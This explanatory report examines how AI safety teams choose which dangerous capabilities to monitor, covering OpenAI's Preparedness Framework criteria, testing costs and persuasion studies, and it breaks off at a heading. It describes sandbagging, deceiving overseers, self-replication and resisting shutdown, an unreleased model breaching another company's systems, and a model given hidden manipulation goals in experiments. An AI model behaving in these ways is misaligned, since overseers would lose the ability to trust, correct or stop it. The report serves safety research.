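# How AI safety teams choose which emerging capabilities to monitor

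## What it means to decide which AI capabilities to watch

AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups test new AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. A general-purpose model can gain far more abilities than any of these organisations can test. Each organisation therefore chooses a set of capabilities to follow, which this report calls its watch list. Drawing up the list is a form of triage, like hospital staff sorting patients by urgency when they cannot treat everyone at once.

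### Why a choice is needed

The most capable models pick up abilities that nobody set out to give them. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time). In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that it wrote working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the new model for this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the jump to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Such broad improvements probably strengthen many other abilities too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by experts from many countries, even developers often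 find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new abilities.

Testing is expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares AI agents (models that work through long tasks with software tools), spent about $40,000 to run nine models once each on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). One run is not enough, the paper explains, because on one benchmark an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running every test eight times would cost roughly $320,000, which a company that spends $50 million or more on training a model can afford but a university group often can't.

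Many tests need people as well as computers. Before saying that a model can do a month of a programmer's work, testers want to know that the task takes a programmer a month. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, estimated that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and doubted that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs to do it.

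Biology shows what a thorough capability test involves and why a written benchmark may not replace it. Models had been outscoring experts on written biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those scores meant that a beginner with a model could do the laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and the AI group got further through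 most of the intermediate steps. Still, the benchmarks alone would have suggested a larger benefit. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper came out the following February, the companies had newer models.

Nobody can spend six months testing every ability of every model. Testers told Axios that they sometimes had days with a model before its release, where they once had weeks, and that they often shared one connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Companies grant this access voluntarily, so outside groups can't insist on more. Waiting until tests get cheaper is also risky. Cottier (2025) pointed out in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, so an ability that is expensive to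 test for today may soon be available to many users.

### Five working terms

A *capability* is something an AI system can do when someone prompts, equips or trains it to, even if it doesn't do so in ordinary use.

A *threat model* describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, the steps involved, and the abilities those steps need. Someone who worries that a burglar will use the garden ladder to climb to the back bedroom has a threat model, and can see from it that they should lock up the ladder.

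A *capability evaluation* is a test of whether, or how well, a model can do something. A common weakness is that the results may not apply in other conditions, just as a half-hour driving test on quiet roads may reveal little about how someone would drive on a motorway at night.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. A model may score higher with better instructions, a web browser or more computing time, so a test without them can underestimate its ability. Safety training can also hide a model's ability, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it.

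A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which an organisation says stronger safeguards are needed. Setting one is like a riverside town deciding in dry weather how high the river must rise before it closes its floodgates.

### Three decisions

Triage begins with deciding which capabilities to put on the list. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, started with possible dangers in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous operation. It then narrowed the list with two outside organisations, METR and SaferAI, prioritising capabilities by their potential impact and by how feasible they were to measure and monitor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this account from G42's safety framework, the published policy in which a company sets out its severe risks and its response to them. OpenAI applies five criteria, and some independent researchers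 ask experts to map the milestones on the way to a danger. G42's use of measurability as a criterion deserves some suspicion, because a team that favours what it can measure will have good data on its list but may have nothing on a worse danger that is hard to test.

An organisation must also decide how closely to follow each item. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body whose members build such models, distinguishes three depths of testing:

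- A relative assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe enough. It relies mostly on automated benchmarks and takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular ability whose absence, in the view of experts, holds attackers back. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, longer if the results look worrying.
- A threat simulation has people or models work through a large part of a harmful scenario with safe substitutes, much as the novices did in the trial by Hong and colleagues. It gives the most direct evidence and uses so many resources that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running it periodically instead of for every release.

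The third decision is what should cause a team to raise or lower a capability's priority, or drop it from the list. Some developers run quick tests throughout training and treat a sudden jump in scores as an indicator, meaning an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a development is getting closer. A jump prompts them to run slower tests. An unexpectedly low score can do the same, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Events outside the laboratory can also change the list. G42 named near misses at any company, advice from trusted experts and changes in industry standards as reasons to add a capability, but gave no examples of reasons to remove one. If the list only grows, the same testers will have less time for each capability every year, so rules for removing capabilities are as important as rules for adding them.

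All three decisions depend on somebody noticing things, and AI teams can borrow methods for this from horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of developments that are not yet established. The toolkit from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge separates two kinds. Exploratory scanning is an open-ended search for the first signals of issues that nobody has yet identified. Issue-centred scanning is a search for more signals that an already identified issue is, or isn't, emerging. Most capability evaluation is issue-centred, because somebody has to name an ability before anybody can write a test for it.

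Conservation scientists have a fairly strict procedure for exploratory scanning, which Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) describe in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*. About 25 experts each submit two to five issues anonymously. Everyone scores all the issues for novelty, plausibility and potential impact, and the organisers keep about twice as many as they finally want. Each expert then looks for evidence for and against roughly five of these, usually outside their own specialty, on the theory that outsiders have fewer preconceptions. After a workshop, the group scores the issues again, and the top 15 are published. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the signals mean much, and the OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, which draws on 129 such exercises from 2020 to 2025, lists interpreting early signals among the challenges.

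### What a place on the list is worth

Once a scan has produced more candidates than a team can follow, the team needs some way to compare them. A simple formula for the value of watching a capability until the next review is:

value = (chance that it becomes harmful before the next review) × (chance that monitoring detects it in time) × (harm) × (share of the harm that a warning could avert) − cost

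The figures below are invented. Harm is in arbitrary units, and the last column leaves out cost.

| Capability | Chance of becoming harmful | Chance of timely detection | Harm | Share a warning could avert | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.5 | 12 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 18 |

Capability B is a higher priority to watch than capability A, because its harm would be ten times as large and a warning would avert most of it. This is true even though A is six times as likely to become harmful and the tests for it are twice as good. If watching B costs over 6 units more than watching A, A becomes the higher priority.

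Testers have most control over the chance of detection. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how it might behave. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and give a set of tests a sensitivity, r, at each point on the scale. If r is constant and a model has gone a distance d past a threshold, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing is 1 − e^(−rd). This chance is zero at the moment of crossing and rises as the model moves further past the threshold, so some delay is unavoidable, though more sensitive tests shorten it. Returns to sensitivity also diminish. At a given distance past the threshold, raising B's chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.8 would take about three times the sensitivity. That would double B's value to 36, so the investment is worthwhile if it costs less than 18 units. Bova and colleagues advise dividing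 effort between tests for the most severe dangers and tests just around the level that models have currently reached. A team that runs only the second kind follows ordinary progress well but may be very late to notice a sudden jump in capability.

Such numbers can hardly be trusted as measurements. B's lead over A disappears if the true value of any one of its four factors is a third lower than the guess. For instance, the chance of harm might be 3.3% instead of 5%, and nobody can tell those two apart for an ability that no model yet has. Bova and colleagues concede that detection rates will usually be hard to quantify. According to the Frontier Model Forum, there is also no agreed method for turning even a realistic simulation into an estimate of real-world risk. CSER mostly limits the numerical judgements in its scans to when something might emerge and how urgently it needs further research.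 That limit seems sensible here too. A gap of 18 to 12 should not decide which ability to watch, but a hundredfold gap is probably too large to come from errors in the guesses alone.

The formula is useful for locating disagreements. Two people who rank A and B differently can find out whether they differ about the likelihood, the harm or the quality of the tests, though only the quality of the tests is easy to investigate. The formula leaves out the possibility that another laboratory would raise the alarm anyway, in which case only the extra chance of detection that monitoring adds should count. It also leaves out false alarms, which are flags for developments that do not come. These belong under cost, and can become the largest part of it when the danger is rare.

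### Four kinds of miss

A miss is a real development that the monitoring team failed to flag in time. The failure can happen at four points, and each needs a different fix.

A team may miss a capability because it was *never listed* as a candidate for monitoring. Better tests don't help in this case, because the team had no plan to test for the capability. The main remedy is exploratory scanning. This kind of miss is also the hardest to study, since organisations seldom publish the candidates they failed to think of, and almost any surprise seems in hindsight as if it should have been obvious.

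A capability may be *listed but not measured*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names capabilities that developers should consider when they assess severe risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies in the code. The benchmarks deal with general knowledge, reasoning, social bias and truthfulness. On average, 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions dealt with the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and none covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. An outsider relying on these benchmarks would have learned nothing about those three abilities, which are among the most relevant to losing control of an AI system. The abilities may still have been measured elsewhere, since companies run their own tests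 for dangerous abilities.

The third kind, *measured with weak elicitation*, is more misleading because it produces a reassuring number. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), indicates how large the error can be. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model may process on a task. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million on a set of cybersecurity tasks, the length of task that the best models could complete four times out of five rose from about 2 hours to about 14, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert some 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A score that is still rising when a model reaches the cap is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A higher cap does not help on every task,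 though. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual cap.

Last, a capability may be *seen but not acted on*. The test works and someone records the result, but the harm happens much as it would have without the test. Wintle and colleagues describe the same risk in horizon scanning, where useful findings go unused because other, usually non-scientific, considerations drive the decision, or because it is unclear who should respond. They suspect the risk is greater when no decision-maker asked for the scan. AI developers partly address this by naming in advance a person who has the authority to stop a release and who formally accepts any remaining risk if it goes ahead, a practice the Frontier Model Forum describes.

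## OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track. It published them in April 2025 in the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI's framework sorts capabilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. OpenAI monitors Tracked Categories most closely, testing for them whenever it releases a frontier model and preparing safeguards in case the model crosses a capability threshold. Research Categories are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. For these, the company promises to develop threat models and better evaluations. All other capabilities fall outside the framework, including persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

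The table compares this sorting with the one that OpenAI (2023) made in the first version of the framework.

| Capability | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, under "model autonomy" | Tracked |
| Help with nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research |
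| Autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving, copying itself and gaining resources) | Tracked, under "model autonomy" | Research |
| Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan without human direction) | Tracked, under "model autonomy" | Research |
| Sandbagging (performing differently in safety tests than in real use) | Not named | Research |
| Undermining safeguards (for example by deceiving its overseers) | Deception tests only, under persuasion | Research |
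| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical, while Research Categories have none. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. It reaches Critical when it creates an unprecedented kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic training real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones.

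### The five tests

The tests depend on a definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that cost a country $5 billion and killed nobody would fall well short of this threshold. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers smaller harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size.

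To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that is:

1. *Plausible.* Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* At least one plausible threat model in the area ends in harm of the size defined above.
4. *Net new.* People could not already bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using the tools that existed before frontier AI. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline.
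5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* Either people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to put it right. A slow harm that society could still correct does not count.

The fixed baseline of 2021 is sensible. If testers compared each model only with the previous one, a danger could grow in many small steps without any single step looking new.

### Three capabilities put through the tests

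OpenAI does not give a test-by-test verdict for each capability, but the reasons it does give are enough to reconstruct most of one.

Help with biological weapons meets all five criteria. The path to harm is plausible and fairly well mapped, and OpenAI's evaluations follow it through five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI considers the risk measurable because experts can write questions about each stage, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and testers can check whether a model can order ingredients online. The risk is severe because a new agent that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects could cause millions of deaths. It is net new because a model's help could let novices make known agents, which only some experts could do in 2021. The harm would be hard to remedy because, as OpenAI notes, society has few safeguards against a new agent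 of this kind.

Measurability is the criterion met least clearly. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggested that written biology tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner, so they may not track the potential for harm very closely. OpenAI partly allows for this by supplementing its automated tests with slower "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies, but it doesn't say how closely a test must track the potential for harm.

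Tests can also underestimate a capability, and OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound, which would require adding a safety margin to the results. OpenAI has since moved some way towards this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 on complying with Californian and European law, says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

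Autonomous replication and adaptation is in the research tier. OpenAI defines it as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, without using an ability from a Tracked Category. The last condition excludes many cases, since a model that hacked into servers to run copies of itself would presumably count under cybersecurity. The remaining cases are models that cause a disaster by other means, perhaps after earning money and renting computers. It is harder to see how such a model would cause thousands of deaths.

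The ability would probably count as net new, since no software in 2021 could support itself and adapt in this way. It would probably also count as irremediable, because OpenAI argued in 2023 that a model that had replicated and survived would be very difficult to control. The problem must lie with the other three criteria, and OpenAI summarizes it by saying that the threat models are not yet mature enough.

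This was a steep demotion. Under the 2023 version, a model that could profitably survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction would have reached Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop making it more capable until safeguards brought the risk down. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, strongly opposes the change. It argues that autonomy is emerging rapidly, and that results from a new benchmark, RepliBench, showed that models were close to replicating on their own.

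A benchmark shows that people can measure at least parts of the ability, but not that the scores track severe harm, as OpenAI's test requires. A model might copy itself many times and hurt nobody. Still, it is odd that in 2025 OpenAI found the threat too poorly understood to track, when sixteen months earlier it had understood the threat well enough to make it grounds for halting development.

Nuclear weapons fail the criteria for a different reason. The harm would be severe and immediate, and a path to it exists, although OpenAI points to large physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material and specialised equipment. They most clearly fail on measurement, because much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. OpenAI therefore moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research tier,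 while continuing to build safeguards against dangerous requests and to test how well its models refuse them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts this move as reasonable prioritisation.

OpenAI lacks the access it would need to write these tests, but this doesn't reduce the danger. Some government scientists have the necessary clearance, and OpenAI's criterion would allow it to adopt tests they write. In April 2025, the company said it would consult US national security bodies on how best to assess these risks. Thirteen months later, in the governance document, OpenAI gave the same reasons in nearly the same words and again said it would consult them.

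### Who decides, and how an item moves up

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, approves the threat models for Tracked Categories and reviews the test results. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints its members to one-year terms. The group only makes recommendations, while the leadership makes the decisions and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

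A research item can move up to the tracked tier by the same route. OpenAI promises to review the latest findings on each item periodically. The advisory group then judges whether they justify recommending a change to the framework, and the leadership decides. Replication is the only one of the five items for which OpenAI lists promotion to the tracked tier as a potential response. The company does not say how much evidence promotion would require, and the only deadline is a general commitment to review the framework at least once a year. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* advises assuming that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, because neither the advisory group nor the board is likely to object successfully.

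### What the research tier has produced

A capability has to meet all five criteria, so strength on one cannot make up for weakness on another. In the simple formula given earlier for the value of monitoring a capability, a large enough harm can outweigh poor tests. Under OpenAI's rules, however, a danger that might kill millions goes untracked if nobody can measure it, while a much smaller one with good tests gets a threshold and regular testing. As a result, the company may learn the least about dangers it already understands poorly.

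Still, there is a decent case for the rule. Tracking a capability commits OpenAI to holding back a model that crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards. If nobody could measure whether a model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI would have to guess, and under commercial pressure it would probably guess that the model was fine. Dangers that OpenAI can't yet measure go in the research tier, where it has promised to develop the missing threat models and evaluations, and the tier's usefulness depends on how good those are.

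OpenAI has published some tests that bear on the subjects of its Research Categories. The safety report for one of its models, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, includes evaluations of deceptive behaviour, which is one way of undermining safeguards. OpenAI uses them mainly to check that a new model isn't markedly worse than earlier ones. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) also reported that OpenAI's new Astra model had never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions. These results are useful, but because Research Categories have no thresholds, no score on such a test would by itself oblige OpenAI to hold back a model.

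Threat models have also made some progress. The governance document of May 2026 contains a three-level scale for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At the first level, a model may subtly underperform in a test when told to. At the second, it can hide flaws in software that survive expert review. At the third, it can acquire resources while people are actively trying to stop it. These levels correspond quite well to sandbagging, undermining safeguards and replication. OpenAI calls the scale exploratory, except where it concerns self-improvement.

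OpenAI wrote that document to meet legal requirements, so the scale may owe as much to lawmakers as to the research tier. The document also sets a far lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI therefore uses two definitions of severe harm, and their dollar thresholds differ by a factor of hundreds.

OpenAI does not appear to have made any promotions. Reviews are nearly impossible to count from outside, because their results go to the advisory group and the public gets summaries only "where feasible". Without a summary, an outsider has no good way to tell whether a review found nothing or never happened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's firmer commitment, to publish results with each major release, names only the Tracked Categories, and that it is unclear whether or when the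 company will measure the research items at all. The first safety report under the new rules, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, gave the advisory group's verdict on the three Tracked Categories.

That may improve. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) have begun evaluating the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring systems. Those subjects are close to sandbagging and undermining safeguards, but not to nuclear weapons.

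### The search for unknown unknowns

The research tier is for dangers that somebody has already named. In the 2023 version, OpenAI wrote that its list of tracked risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and also promised to search continually for what it called unknown unknowns. This was exploratory scanning, in the sense used earlier. The Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, was responsible for the search and for making the case for any new category. It was also supposed to report monthly to the advisory group, the leadership and the board.

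In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk given shortly before the framework came out, the team's first head, Madry (2023), named paranoia as a guiding principle because a team that carefully checks the things it naturally thinks of may still miss something important. Madry expected some risks to be discovered only after release, once large numbers of people were using the models in ways that a few experts would never imagine. The team also planned to gather ideas from outsiders. In a statement to the US Senate, Madry repeated the promise that the search would be continuous.

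A sample scorecard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* suggests why the idea was awkward in practice. It gave "Unknown Unknowns" its own row, below cybersecurity, persuasion and the other categories, and rated the risk Low both before and after safeguards. The ratings were illustrative, but it is hard to see what evidence could have justified any rating in that row.

The 2025 version omits the workstream, and OpenAI's list of twelve key changes does not mention its removal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the removal, saying that the idea never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. This is one critic's judgement, but little public evidence contradicts it. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards did not have their own categories in 2023, so the search may have identified them, but OpenAI doesn't say where they came from.

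Part of the function survives, because OpenAI now chooses its categories through a "holistic risk assessment" that could add a newly noticed danger to the list. The assessment draws on OpenAI's own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. But one team no longer has an explicit duty to look for new dangers and report every month, even if it finds none. Losing the scorecard row was no great loss, but the duty was worth keeping, because a search can be useful without producing a risk rating. For example, the conservation scientists described earlier publish 15 emerging issues at a time without being expected to rate the risk from threats they haven't identified.

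The 2025 version also gives forecasting a smaller role. In one example scenario from the 2023 version, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models, uses this to project that cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, and asks for an urgent decision. In the 2025 version, OpenAI still promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but it says much less about how it would predict that.

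### The reorganisation and the promised rewrite

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and later added OpenAI's denial, at which point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, explaining that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither OpenAI nor the Financial Times disputes that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate subjects.

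Whether that counts as disbanding a team depends partly on what "disbanding" means. Dividing the work by subject could even improve the testing, if it puts the people who measure cyberattack skills next to those who understand them best. Constantin worries that no single team now has a full view of the work, though OpenAI could reply that its head of safety does.

The three subjects the spokesperson named are the three Tracked Categories. The spokesperson didn't say who is responsible for replication, sandbagging or nuclear weapons, or for finding dangers that aren't on any list yet. OpenAI may well have people responsible for these whom it didn't mention. If it doesn't, a capability that fits none of the three subjects is now more likely to be missed because nobody ever listed it.

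OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would also change the framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework and go beyond it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had already begun. The plans OpenAI described are mostly for safeguards during training, such as closer monitoring and better isolation from the internet. The company also wants the framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models, which could mean new categories, but it did not mention the five tests or the research tier.

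OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. The yearly review it had promised was due in April, and in May OpenAI (2026) still described the existing framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it rated Astra Critical using the April 2025 thresholds.

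## Persuasion: dropped by one laboratory, added by another

Between April and September 2025, three leading AI companies made different decisions about persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do by talking to them. OpenAI dropped it from its safety framework, Anthropic left it in a footnote, and Google DeepMind added a closely related ability, harmful manipulation. They had much the same evidence, and it was mixed. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was on average about as persuasive as people. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

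Some of the disagreement could be about words. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them to get around that scrutiny. For example, a chatbot is persuading if it lists the real costs of a new tax, but manipulating if it invents a deadline to scare someone into signing a petition. The companies' concerns overlap more than their labels do, though, since OpenAI's discussion of persuasion is largely about political manipulation and influence operations.

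### The case for each decision

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires mass casualties or enormous economic damage, and because many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would rely on rules against using its products for political manipulation, campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. It also supported state bills in Florida and California on content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from).

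There is a good argument for dropping persuasion. A persuasive chatbot needs an audience, and how many people it reaches depends on accounts, platforms and money, which no test of the model can measure. But a company that monitors its customers may notice a thousand accounts pushing the same story. Persuasion is also hard to remove from a model, because arguing for a falsehood and explaining a diagnosis take similar skills. Finally, opponents and journalists can answer back, so much of the harm is slow and correctable, and OpenAI's criteria exclude harm of that kind.

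The weakest part of OpenAI's reasoning is its definition of severe harm. If a foreign government swung an election by covert persuasion, the result might shape the country for decades, but it would not count as severe harm if it killed no one and caused no damage that an economist could price. OpenAI could still have put persuasion in its research tier but chose not to. That tier covers persuasion only in its definition of long-range autonomy, which includes successful social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving access or help.

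Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect in May of that year. In a footnote, the company recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts, but that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. This is a reasonable objection to setting a capability threshold, because an arbitrary one could trigger burdensome safeguards for a harmless model or fail to trigger them for a dangerous one.

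It is a less convincing reason not to monitor the capability at all. The same policy had a second list, for capabilities that needed significant investigation and whose thresholds and safeguards were still unclear. Persuasion seems to fit that description, but the list's only entry was cyber operations.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it monitors in September 2025 and has kept it since. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google would then need internal approval and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before releasing the model outside the company. Google still labels the threshold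 exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

The best argument for listing a poorly understood danger is that somebody then has to work out how to test for it. A provisional threshold is also easy to revise. Google largely shares OpenAI's view that society can defend itself against AI persuasion, but still set a threshold for it. Because of these defences, and because the harm would be slower, Google recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, the same level as for its biological and cyberattack thresholds.

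### Back on a list, for legal reasons

In May 2026, harmful manipulation returned to an OpenAI document as one of four risk categories in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal compliance document. The category includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The other three categories are cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

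The other three categories each have a three-level scale, with examples of what a model can do at each level, but manipulation has no scale. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It also repeats its 2025 position in more detail, arguing that monitoring models after release may address these risks better than testing them beforehand.

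OpenAI therefore covers manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators but not in the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of its approach. In the terms used earlier, the capability was unlisted and is now listed but not measured, at least by any test OpenAI has tied to a decision.

### Google's own tests

Google published its tests in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which describes nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in one direction. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on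 it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

Akbulut and colleagues gave two versions of the AI the same kind of hidden goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's messages contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet both versions changed more minds about policy than the cards did, and the difference between the two versions was not significant. Counting a model's manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect on people.

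The results also varied by task and country, so a single test in one country would not have shown much of this variation. In the investment task, both versions beat the cards on most measures. In the health task, people who talked to the version told not to deceive were less likely than people who read the cards to become surer of their view. Participants in India responded differently from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

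These experiments can't show whether a model has crossed Google's threshold, because the threshold refers to severe harm, which would be unethical to cause. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, the supplements and the charities, and put only small sums at stake. Their measure of success also counts anyone who changed their mind, including people persuaded by a good argument.

### AI against champion debaters

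The strongest evidence of AI's persuasive ability appeared in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much participants' opinions changed, relative to the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something neutral.

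| Human persuaders | Number | Change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped to choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. These debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

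The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

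In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects had mostly faded months later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, the AI's advantage over the canvassers had also disappeared.

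### Eight weeks of covert argument

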